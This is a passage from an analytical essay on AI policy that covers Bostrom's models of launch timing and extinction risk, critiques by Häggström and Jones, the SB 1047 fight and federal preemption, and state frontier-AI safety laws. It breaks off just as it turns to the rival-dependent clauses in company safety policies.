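The limit is this high because the assumed gain in lifespan is so large. If success extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the limit would fall to 33 percent. If it added only five years, the limit would be 11 percent. Bostrom also considers cases where life gets better as well as longer. Doubling its quality raises the 33 percent limit to 67 percent but barely changes the 97 percent limit.

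Bostrom notes in a footnote that the chance of catastrophe could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One critic imagined a plan to kill 97 percent of people for certain and give the remaining 3 percent 1,400 years each. The model rates this plan exactly as good as a gamble with a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and a 3 percent chance that everyone gets 1,400 years. Almost anyone would call the plan monstrous, but for anyone who cares about the future it is better than the gamble, because it would leave survivors who could have children.

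Bostrom answered that the 97 percent figure shows only when launching raises life expectancy, and that he never meant it as an acceptable risk. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that the lottery would leave a few people with vast lifespans and everyone else with nothing. The point about inequality is fair, but the moral distinction is weaker, because a company that launches a system it believes may kill everyone is actively creating that risk. The critic also noted that Bostrom's later models often favour launching at risks of around 30 percent, where the same comparison applies.

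### When waiting pays

Most safety constraints would delay AI, and very few would prevent it permanently. Judging a constraint therefore usually means asking how much safer the delay must make AI to justify the deaths in the meantime.

Suppose that a launch today has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and that a year of safety work would lower this to 18 percent. If the launch happens now, an average of 800 out of every 1,000 people reach the long life that success would bring. About 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year, so if the launch is delayed by a year, 992.5 of the 1,000 are still alive. On average, 82 percent of them, or about 814, then reach that long life, 14 more than if the launch happens now.

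The general rule compares two percentages. Waiting pays as long as

**yearly fall in risk ÷ chance of success > yearly death rate**

In the example, dividing a fall of 2 percentage points by an 80 percent chance of success gives 2.5 percent, more than three times the death rate. The rule leaves out the value of the year people live through while they wait, and including it would favour waiting slightly more.

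Bostrom's own timing model has the same structure. Safety work removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year, and the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

**(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)**

Here m₀ is the death rate before the launch, m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5 percent and m₁ at 0.07 percent. His formula gives the delays below. A 10 percent yearly fall means that a risk of 20 percent drops to 18 percent after one year.

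| Risk if launched today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 5% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
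| 95% | 31 years | 21 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |
| Risk at which waiting stops paying | 69% | 32% | 19% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

In the model, a long delay is worthwhile only when the risk is high and safety work progresses neither very fast nor very slowly. Fast progress makes a long delay unnecessary. If progress is very slow, people die during the delay while the risk barely falls, so an immediate launch is the better choice even at a 50 percent risk of extinction.

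Bostrom's yearly death rate of 2.5 percent is more than three times the real one. He chose it because, held constant, it gives an average of 40 more years of life. But most deaths come in old age and much of the world is young, so far fewer people will die in the next few years than the model assumes. For a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's rate gives a delay of eight months, while a rate of 0.75 percent, which is close to the real rate, gives eleven years. The right answer is somewhat below eleven years, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but it is much closer to a decade than to eight months.

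A modest concern for later generations also changes the results. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a twentieth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of about 9 years and a launch at 32 percent risk. If people now alive would give up a tenth of their expected lifespan to protect those who come after them, they could wait about 22 years and launch at 16 percent.

### What the extra years are worth

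Bostrom then changes how the model values life. Many economists count a benefit for less the later it comes. Discounting at 3 percent a year shrinks the value of centuries of extra life but barely changes how much the danger of dying soon counts, so it favours waiting. Assuming a better life after the launch favours launching sooner, because each year of delay then postpones something more valuable. People may also value the tenth extra century less than the first extra decade, which makes a gamble on a very long life less attractive.

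The table below shows the effect of these adjustments under Bostrom's formulas, for a risk of 50 percent that falls by a tenth each year. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumption | Best delay |
|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years |
| Discount later years by 3% a year | 11.3 years |
| Life after success is twice as good | 6.7 years |
| Extra years lose value as life gets longer | 8.4 years |

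None of this transforms the result, which depends far more on the starting risk and the speed of safety work.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. Someone who is 85 or gravely ill can't wait ten years for a safer launch, and someone in misery has less to lose if the launch fails. Many moral philosophers think policy should give extra weight to the worst off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor would gain most from it.

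This is the most humane form of the upside argument, but it relies on a contestable idea of who is badly off. If a person who reaches 70 has already had a full life, the worst off are the young people whom a failed launch would kill, and the best delay becomes much longer. Bostrom rejects the idea that 70 years is a full life. He thinks people undervalue late life because they picture it with today's illnesses, and he cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients over 80 would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

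People also want things that a count of healthy years leaves out. Critics of the paper mentioned happy lives for their children, a world they can understand, and humanity's survival for its own sake. Bostrom expects people's wishes for their families to roughly cancel out, because a grandmother may accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want an earlier one for hers. But this argument covers only relatives who already exist. It doesn't account for a couple who hope for grandchildren, or for anyone who would be sorry to see humanity die out.

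The models also have only two outcomes, a long healthy life or death. Some critics fear that whoever controls superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If some launches that count as successes would end that way, the expected benefit of launching is smaller and the tolerable risk is lower.

Bostrom acknowledges that effective treatments for ageing, if found without superintelligence, would change his conclusions. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, waiting 50 years for a safer launch would lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than ten years does now. Critics complained that he never estimates how likely such treatments are, although narrower AI tools might help to find them. He replied that progress on longevity would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile, but that such progress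 has been slow so far.

### Fast to capability, then a pause

In Bostrom's most detailed model, unlike those described so far, the usefulness of a year of safety work depends on when it happens. Before superintelligence exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess what will carry over. Once they have a system they could launch, they can probe it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress at that stage, then about a year of fast progress, then several slower years as the easy problems run out.

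With this pattern, the best plan is often to reach the capability quickly and then pause before full deployment, usually for some months or a few years. He sums it up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some versions, even speeding up the early stage is beneficial, because the most productive safety work can begin sooner.

Bostrom also adds safety tests. At the start, nobody in this model knows whether the risk is 1 percent, 99 percent or one of five levels in between. Researchers run a new test each time their work has removed another fifth of the risk, and a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 10 percent risk passes nine times in ten and one with a 20 percent risk passes eight times in ten, so researchers can't reliably tell them apart from a single result. They can recognize a very dangerous system by its repeated failures. The best policy is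 to launch early if the system keeps passing and to continue working if it keeps failing. Testing improves the expected outcome in every scenario he examines, if the people in charge will act on the results.

The upside argument here supports a safety constraint at the moment when commercial pressure to launch would be strongest. But the advice depends heavily on guesses that safety research will surge once the system exists and that its developers will be able to stop at that point. Bostrom observes that the leading developers are only a few months apart, so a company that has raced to build the system may find its competitors close behind. There may also be no clear moment when a system is finished but harmless, since developers use new models inside their own companies before releasing them.

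Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse a later one. Work could move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Chips and algorithms could keep improving, so that AI would leap forward when the pause ended. A temporary pause could also become permanent. He thinks a pause in which the leading developer spends its own lead on safety carries fewer of these dangers than a government ban, because it ends when a competitor catches up. He concludes that his analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy.

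In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's statement that he is only exploring the person-affecting view "a kind of deniability clause". Häggström argues that writers are responsible for what they choose to study and publish, especially when the analysis that counts future people may come too late. He dreads Bostrom's paper reaching policymakers. He also doubts that ordinary people share the preferences in the model, and expects most of them to respond with disbelief if asked what risk of extinction they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000.

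Häggström's most serious objection concerns consent, which Bostrom's paper does not address. A surgeon asks the patient before operating, but the people who launch a superintelligence would be risking everyone's lives. Häggström accepts that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, and proposes requiring the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. This is a real weakness in the surgery comparison, which shows at most that a patient might reasonably agree to the operation. A permanent ban would raise a similar problem, because it would also decide the fate of people nobody had asked, including patients with no other hope. A delay of a year or two is easier to defend on grounds of consent because it leaves the decision open.

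### Growth against the risk of extinction

The economist Charles Jones reached a more divided result by asking what faster growth is worth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises economic growth from 2 percent a year to 10 percent but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. Society should use it if

**(1 − chance of extinction) × welfare with AI > welfare without AI**

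The largest acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called gamma. When gamma is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. When it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when it is 3, a quarter as much. For values above 1, welfare can't rise above a fixed limit, however much a person consumes. Jones starts from the fact that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, judging by what they pay to avoid danger.

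| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Most economists who study these questions use a gamma above 1. On that assumption, growth alone justifies very little risk of extinction, and even infinite wealth justifies only a few percent, because a person who already lives well gains little from more goods. The acceptable risk is much higher if AI also lengthens lives. When gamma is 2, cutting the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent raises the acceptable risk from 4.9 percent to 29 percent. Extra years of life keep their value better than extra goods do, and they are the same kind of good that extinction would take away.

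Jones's results therefore make economic growth a poor reason to override a safety constraint that reduces even a small risk of extinction. They give far more support to overriding it if AI is expected to let people live much longer.

The results are also sensitive to the assumed risk when gamma is 1. In another version of the model, each year of using AI carries a risk of extinction. If that risk is 1 percent, society should use AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich. If it is 2 percent, society should not use AI at all. Jones calls these two risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to illustrate this sensitivity, since nobody knows the actual risk.

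Giving future people much more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable risk in Jones's model. With unlimited consumption and a gamma of 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent if lifespans stay the same. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 percent to 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer too.

This doesn't contradict Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", because the two calculations concern different choices. Jones models a society that turns AI down and never gets the longer lives, whereas Bostrom considers a delay that only postpones the benefits, so future generations lose almost nothing. Jones accepts that if safety research can lower the risk, it may be best to wait until no further reduction is possible before applying his limits. He also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than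 the certain death of 10 percent of the population, but notes that many people would want a stricter limit for extinction.

### Which constraints the argument can defeat

The timing rule shows how much a constraint must reduce the risk of extinction to justify the delay it causes. The table gives this minimum reduction, in percentage points, for each delay. It assumes today's death rate and counts only people now alive.

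| Length of delay | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 1 year | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 10 years | 7.4 | 6.2 | 3.9 |

These figures favor the upside argument because they assume that each day's delay to AI delays the cures by a day, that success would save everyone still alive, and that nothing else would save them. If success extended lives by less, a smaller reduction in risk would be enough to justify a delay, since a catastrophe would still take away the 40 more years that people already expect to live.

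The argument is strong against a long delay when the risk of catastrophe is small. If that risk starts at 5 percent, a ten-year delay does people now alive more harm than good, even if it removes the risk entirely. A permanent ban is even worse for them, unless catastrophe is nearly certain or medicine can extend life in some other way. The argument also works against rules that slow down medical AI without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, people would die if a law delayed a tool for reading scans because the tool shared a legal category with frontier models.

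The argument has much less force against a short wait before the release of a powerful general model. If the starting risk is 20 percent, a 90-day test period needs to lower it by only 0.15 percentage points, or about one part in 130, to justify the delay. Nobody has measured whether such tests reduce the risk by that much, and they won't reduce it at all if no company would act on the results. But anyone who calls the danger serious and still opposes the wait has to claim that three months of testing would make almost no difference. Rules that require companies to publish safety plans or report accidents may cause no delay, in which case the argument doesn't apply to them.

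If future generations are given full weight, the argument fails against almost any delay that makes a catastrophe less likely. By Bostrom's 2003 estimate, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by one ten-millionth of a percentage point. Most people probably give future generations some weight, but less than full weight. They can accept that delay costs lives and still want the tests, because giving even a little weight to future people lowers every figure in the table.

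## California's SB 1047 and the fight over state AI laws

American technology companies used competition with China as an argument against regulation years before any state tried to regulate frontier AI. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan alarmed American technology and defence circles, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In April 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to the Senate after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. He said that American companies had to be free to innovate in areas such as facial recognition, or "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". In the same answer he accepted a light rule, under which companies would ask for special consent. Abiri adds that Zuckerberg's notes for the hearing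 prepared him to answer any proposal to break up Facebook by saying that it would strengthen Chinese companies.

Transformer has a stake in this debate too. It discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. But people on the other side have also remarked on how well the argument works. In *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’* (Mollman, 2023), the investor describes how those conversations change once China comes up.

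### What SB 1047 required

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms," such as mass deaths or cyberattacks that do at least $500 million in damage. Its final version covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Few if any models on the market at the time exceeded both thresholds. The bill also applied to modified versions of covered models if the changes cost at least $10 million (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*).

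Developers of these models would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to shut down any model they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if a model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It did not require a licence, so a developer that met these requirements could have released its model without waiting for state approval.

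### The campaign against the bill

Marc Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their assembly members. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", as Transformer reports.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the argument at more length in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. The firm wrote that Chinese companies were rapidly catching up with the best American models, which made this the worst time to add unproven burdens. It also warned that developers might leave California for other states or countries, including China. The claim about Chinese companies catching up is the usual argument about rivals, and it is persuasive if the bill would have slowed developers. The warning that developers might move to China is much weaker, because China already had binding rules on generative AI and required security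 assessments before public release.

China was a small part of the letter. The firm listed seven complaints about the bill, and none of them named China. Several were serious:

- **Startups.** The computing power used to train models was growing about fourfold a year, so the bill would soon cover many more companies. The draft also set no minimum cost for some modified models.
- **Perjury.** Company officers would have had to certify a model's risks under penalty of perjury. The firm predicted that lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the documents less useful.
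- **Penalties.** Fines could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. A court could also order a developer to delete a model that other businesses relied on.
- **Standards.** Auditors would have had to check safety without any agreed measure of it.
- **Jurisdiction.** The firm argued that the bill interfered unconstitutionally with trade between states, and that existing law already punished people who build weapons or attack computer networks.

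Wiener amended the bill later that month. He removed the perjury penalty, set the $10 million minimum for modified models, and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. The letter therefore describes a harsher bill than the one that reached the governor.

In *Lies and deception*, the journalist Garrison Lovely accused Andreessen Horowitz of misleading people about startups, since few small companies spend $100 million on training a model. The firm had argued that several startups it funded had raised well over that amount, but a startup can raise $100 million without spending it all on one model. Lovely also noted that more than a hundred researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic supported the bill. The firm's complaint about modified models, though, was reasonable until Wiener's amendments addressed it.

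### Why Newsom vetoed it

The legislature passed the bill by large margins, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) did not mention China or any other competitor. His main objection was that the bill judged models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on better evidence about what AI systems can do.

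Newsom made a mild form of the upside argument, since he worried about curtailing innovation that serves the public good. But he rejected waiting for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing.

Nothing Newsom said in public shows that fear of China decided his veto of SB 1047. Michigan Public (2024) did report the veto against the background of a global AI race, and lobbyists may have raised the race with him in private. He also opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, an industry any governor would want to keep.

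Newsom's reasoning also conflicts with the industry's. Andreessen Horowitz complained that the bill would cover too many small developers, while Newsom complained that it would miss dangerous small models. A bill that satisfied him on this point would have alarmed the firm even more. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which also sets its thresholds by computing power and company size but requires less of the companies above them. His stated objection to such thresholds was therefore not decisive a year later.

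### The attempts to block state laws

After the veto, the industry turned its attention to federal preemption, which blocks states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. In March 2025 OpenAI told the federal government that state AI laws could harm competitiveness and undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership instead. Abiri recounts that Google asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models.

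On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had supported a ten-year moratorium, according to Fortune (2025). The bill offered no federal safety rules to replace the state laws.

The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. That margin overstates the opposition, because a compromise had collapsed just before the vote and even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort to remove it, did not object to preemption in principle. In March 2026 she published her own draft, which would create "one federal rulebook for AI", Biometric Update reported.

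Industry groups also made this argument to voters. In 2025 the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race with China. According to Transformer, its chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead". In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, launched Leading the Future, a political committee that has raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry.

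One of the committee's first targets was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who sponsored the state's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier models. The committee's leaders said the act would "open the door for China to win the global race for AI leadership", according to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*. In the same statement they cited jobs, economic growth and foreign manipulation, but did not explain how publishing a safety plan would cause the country to lose its lead.

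Late in 2025, supporters of preemption tried to attach it to the annual defence bill and failed again. In December, Trump then signed an executive order that called for a single national framework and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so supporters still needed Congress to act.

Some of the resistance came from the right. In *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Autumn Dorsey (2025) argued that competition with China was a reason to keep state protections. She wrote that 83 percent of people in China see AI products as more beneficial than harmful, compared with 39 percent in the United States. China's government can order people to use AI, she argued, but American companies have to win their trust, which will be harder if Washington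 removes state protections. She wanted Congress to pass federal standards before it blocked any state law.

Dorsey is right that a country gains little from AI that its people refuse to use. But her evidence that rules would increase use comes from surveys in which people say they would trust AI more if laws governed it, and people do not always act on such answers. The 83 percent figure also suggests that China hardly needs to compel its people to use AI. Her main worry was chatbots that harm children, so conservatives who agree with her about preemption may not support safety tests for frontier models.

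### What the public thinks

Dorsey cites a poll in which 57 percent of Americans opposed adding preemption to the defence bill and 19 percent supported it. Other surveys suggest that Americans want their country to lead in AI while being uneasy about the technology itself. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* collects three of them:

| Pollster | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
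| RAND | Spring 2025 | 37% rated US leadership in AI as critical |
| NBC News | February–March 2026 | 33% said neither party would handle AI well; 20% preferred Republicans and 19% Democrats |
| Quinnipiac University | March 2026 | 80% were concerned about AI; 70% expected fewer jobs |

None of these questions required a choice between safety rules and a lead over China, so the answers don't show how many people would give up one for the other. They do suggest that a candidate gains little by opposing safety rules outright. Even some politicians who use the race argument have tired of it. Blake Moore, a Republican congressman from Utah, said at a hearing in January 2026 that people kept repeating the phrase about winning the race, and he asked what strategies were behind it.

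### Preemption with something in return

In 2026 members of Congress began to offer federal safety rules in exchange for preemption. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act, which would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would displace a California law that makes companies publish summaries of their training data, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* notes. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft.

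The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it as it stood. The institute wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. In July the sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. The policy director of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praised its narrower preemption in a statement that Capitol Releases carried. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

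Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that in September three senators, including Cruz, were negotiating a bill that would go further and let the government block the release of an unsafe model. A company could challenge the decision in federal court.

| Proposal | What states would lose | Federal rules in return | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Power to regulate AI for ten years | None | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
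| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Power to regulate AI development for three years | Transparency and audits, with state attorneys general sharing enforcement | Sponsors replaced it |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | A narrower set of powers | Safety frameworks, independent audits, incident reports | Introduced in the House |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Their own AI laws, to an extent still unclear | A duty to design against catastrophic risks; power to block models | Negotiators had published no text by mid-September |

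Appeals to American leadership no longer come only from opponents of safety rules. Obernolte says his bill would protect people from catastrophic risk and ensure that the United States "remains the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. Athena Smith and two colleagues expect the differing state laws to continue but think a federal standard has become possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

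### Do safety laws slow developers down?

The rival argument works against a state law only if the law would slow American developers enough to matter. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates that safety rules would cost 1 to 2 percent of what developers spend on training. He started from the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test published models, which he guessed were $5 million and $15 million a year. He then allowed for higher salaries, complexity and delay at the companies. The second percent is for the next round of rules, and covers outside audits and technology for tracking where chips are. He guessed at that figure because he did not know the details of those proposals.

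Rohit Krishnan replied in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, on his blog Strange Loop Canon, that no organisation can keep safety work separate from everything else it does. Each review, he argued, adds people to consult and decisions to wait for, so engineers try fewer ideas. By his figures, about 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, work in the legal department, but he thinks they slow the business by far more than 2.5 percent. He also said that talented young researchers may avoid employers with heavy compliance duties.

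The disagreement matters because higher costs and slower research affect a lead differently. Alexander counts a tenfold advantage in computing power as a lead of one to two years. The table uses that conversion to express higher costs as lost time, and compares that loss with the delay from slower research at a company.

| Effect of the rules | Lead lost |
|---|---|
| Training costs 1% more | 2–3 days, once |
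| Training costs 2% more | 3–6 days, once |
| Training costs 10% more | 15–30 days, once |
| Research goes 2.5% slower | 9 days every year |
| Research goes 10% slower | 37 days every year |

If Alexander is right that the burden is 2 percent of costs, it is trivial, but rules that slowed research by a tenth would set the laboratories back more than three months by the end of the third year, which could matter in a close race. Krishnan doesn't estimate the slowdown, and Facebook is a poor guide to it because its lawyers deal with privacy, advertising, employment and much else. He notes that the laboratories already spend heavily on testing and monitoring their models. A law that requires work they already do should slow them less than having to set up a new legal department.

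Alexander and Krishnan disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Alexander's example of a harmful law is Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which asked institutions that use AI for important decisions to check the AI for discrimination every year. Krishnan concedes that most current proposals do not yet seem burdensome enough to make the United States fall behind. He worries more that rules tend to grow, as they did in banking after 2008 and in aviation after the September 11 attacks.

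Alexander also argues that safety rules could help the American side. SB 53 makes large developers describe how they protect unreleased models from theft, and a rival that stole one would gain years of work at once. Krishnan replies that companies already guard models worth billions of dollars. Neither shows how much security the law has added.

### The laws that passed

Three large states have now passed safety laws for frontier models. The Paypers, a financial news site, describes the California and New York laws in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois one in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

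| Law | In force | Main duties of large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

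Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how SB 53 has affected developers' speed. According to Stan, Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026 as the American companies with the most advanced models. All three are based in California and had by then been working under the law for more than eight months. The exodus that Andreessen Horowitz feared in 2024 has not happened, but a delay of a few weeks could easily go unnoticed.

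This is also a weak test of the earlier warnings. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, and the companies it covers had already promised to publish safety policies, while SB 1047 would have added a shutdown requirement and more liability. A better test would compare the time from finishing a model to releasing it, before and after January 2026, but companies rarely publish both dates. The audits in Illinois may provide clearer evidence, since someone could record the staff time they take.

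### The case for a single national rule

The case against a patchwork of state laws is stronger than the claim that any one of them would make the United States lose the AI race. A company cannot easily train a separate version of a frontier model for each state, so in practice the strictest state can set the rule for the whole country, even though people elsewhere did not elect its legislature. States may also define the same accident differently or set different deadlines for reporting it. No state has the federal government's access to intelligence on how foreign governments might steal or misuse a model.

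Duplicate rules also add more burden than benefit. An incident report may reduce the risk of catastrophe, but sending a second version to another state on a different form adds almost nothing, so even a small delay outweighs the benefit. A state legislature that judges its own bill in isolation has no reason to count the burden of other states' laws. Krishnan lists laws on discrimination in Colorado, digital likenesses in Washington, training data in California and chatbots in Utah, each with its own demands. A large company can hire lawyers to keep track of them all, but a small one may have to give up a product.

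This argument applies less to the frontier safety laws than to state AI laws in general. The main duties in California and New York apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a developer that reports an incident within New York's 72-hour deadline will usually also meet California's 15-day deadline. The burden will grow if the three laws become more different.

The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is also an argument for a federal rule, not for having no rule. The 2025 moratorium would have ended the patchwork without replacing it. The 2026 bills answer the complaint far better, provided that the federal rules are strong enough and somebody enforces them. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) defended sharing enforcement with state attorneys general, arguing that the federal government would then not be "a single point of failure". A state that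 has lost the power to legislate cannot repair a weak federal law, and AI can change a great deal in three years.

### Abiri's critique

The law professor Gilad Abiri has written the most thorough academic attack on the idea behind these campaigns. He calls it the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has secured the lead in AI. He accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race, but argues that the belief holds only if the lead would last, the rules would slow developers enough to matter, and getting ahead without them would make the country safer on balance.

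He rejects all three premises. If rivals catch up within months, a country that drops its safety rules accepts lasting risks in exchange for a brief advantage. Its rivals then feel pressure to drop theirs too, and everyone ends up less safe. He calls this mutually assured deregulation and sees signs of it in China, where regulators removed a blanket licensing requirement from their draft rules on generative AI in 2023.

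Abiri's evidence on whether rules slow companies down is mixed. He reports that British financial firms reached the market 40 percent faster through a regulator's supervised testing scheme, and that firms which completed it attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But the speed comparison is with the regulator's ordinary approval process, so it shows only that one regulatory process was faster than another. The investment figure may also reflect which firms got into the scheme. Review times for new drugs in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress changed the system, but drug companies would still reach the market sooner with no review. He also cites faster data clearance at IBM, but this came from data standards in the company's own governance programme, not from a safety law.

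He acknowledges that bad rules do harm. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and many small banks stopped offering some kinds of loan. He claims that how governments regulate matters more than whether they do, which is easier to defend than his suggestion that safety and speed need not conflict.

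One of Abiri's Chinese examples supports both sides. Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months while they completed a security assessment, although American politicians often assume that Chinese companies work without constraints. The rival argument is therefore wrong to treat safety rules as a burden on Americans alone. But the example also shows that a government that must approve a model before release can delay it by half a year, a far greater burden than anything in SB 53. Abiri adds that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once regulators had standardised the paperwork.

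## How AI companies tied their safety commitments to what rivals do

The safety plans that California and New York now require began as documents that AI companies wrote voluntarily. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Each plan lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will apply once a model has them. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to adopt such a plan, four more joined later, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025.

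The Seoul signatories also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set, and they made no exception for cases where rivals were careless. But the policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic now all let the company consider its rivals' behaviour when deciding how strict its safety measures should be.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

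In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) would leave no time for safety. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised that if a safety-minded project with good values came close to AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

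This promise made a rival's progress a reason for OpenAI to stop racing. The promise was vague, since OpenAI would judge whether a rival qualified and settle the details case by case. But the company took public credit for it in 2023, when *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the clause and a cap on investors' returns among the features of OpenAI's structure that were meant to give it good incentives.

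OpenAI published new principles in April 2026 that dropped its 2018 promise, Euronews (2026) reported. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared AGI to a "ring of power" and wrote that the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that no one had the ring. This is a serious objection to the promise, which would have helped a single project reach AGI first. But the promise was meant to give developers more time for safety work, and sharing the technology widely does not do that.

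### The current clauses

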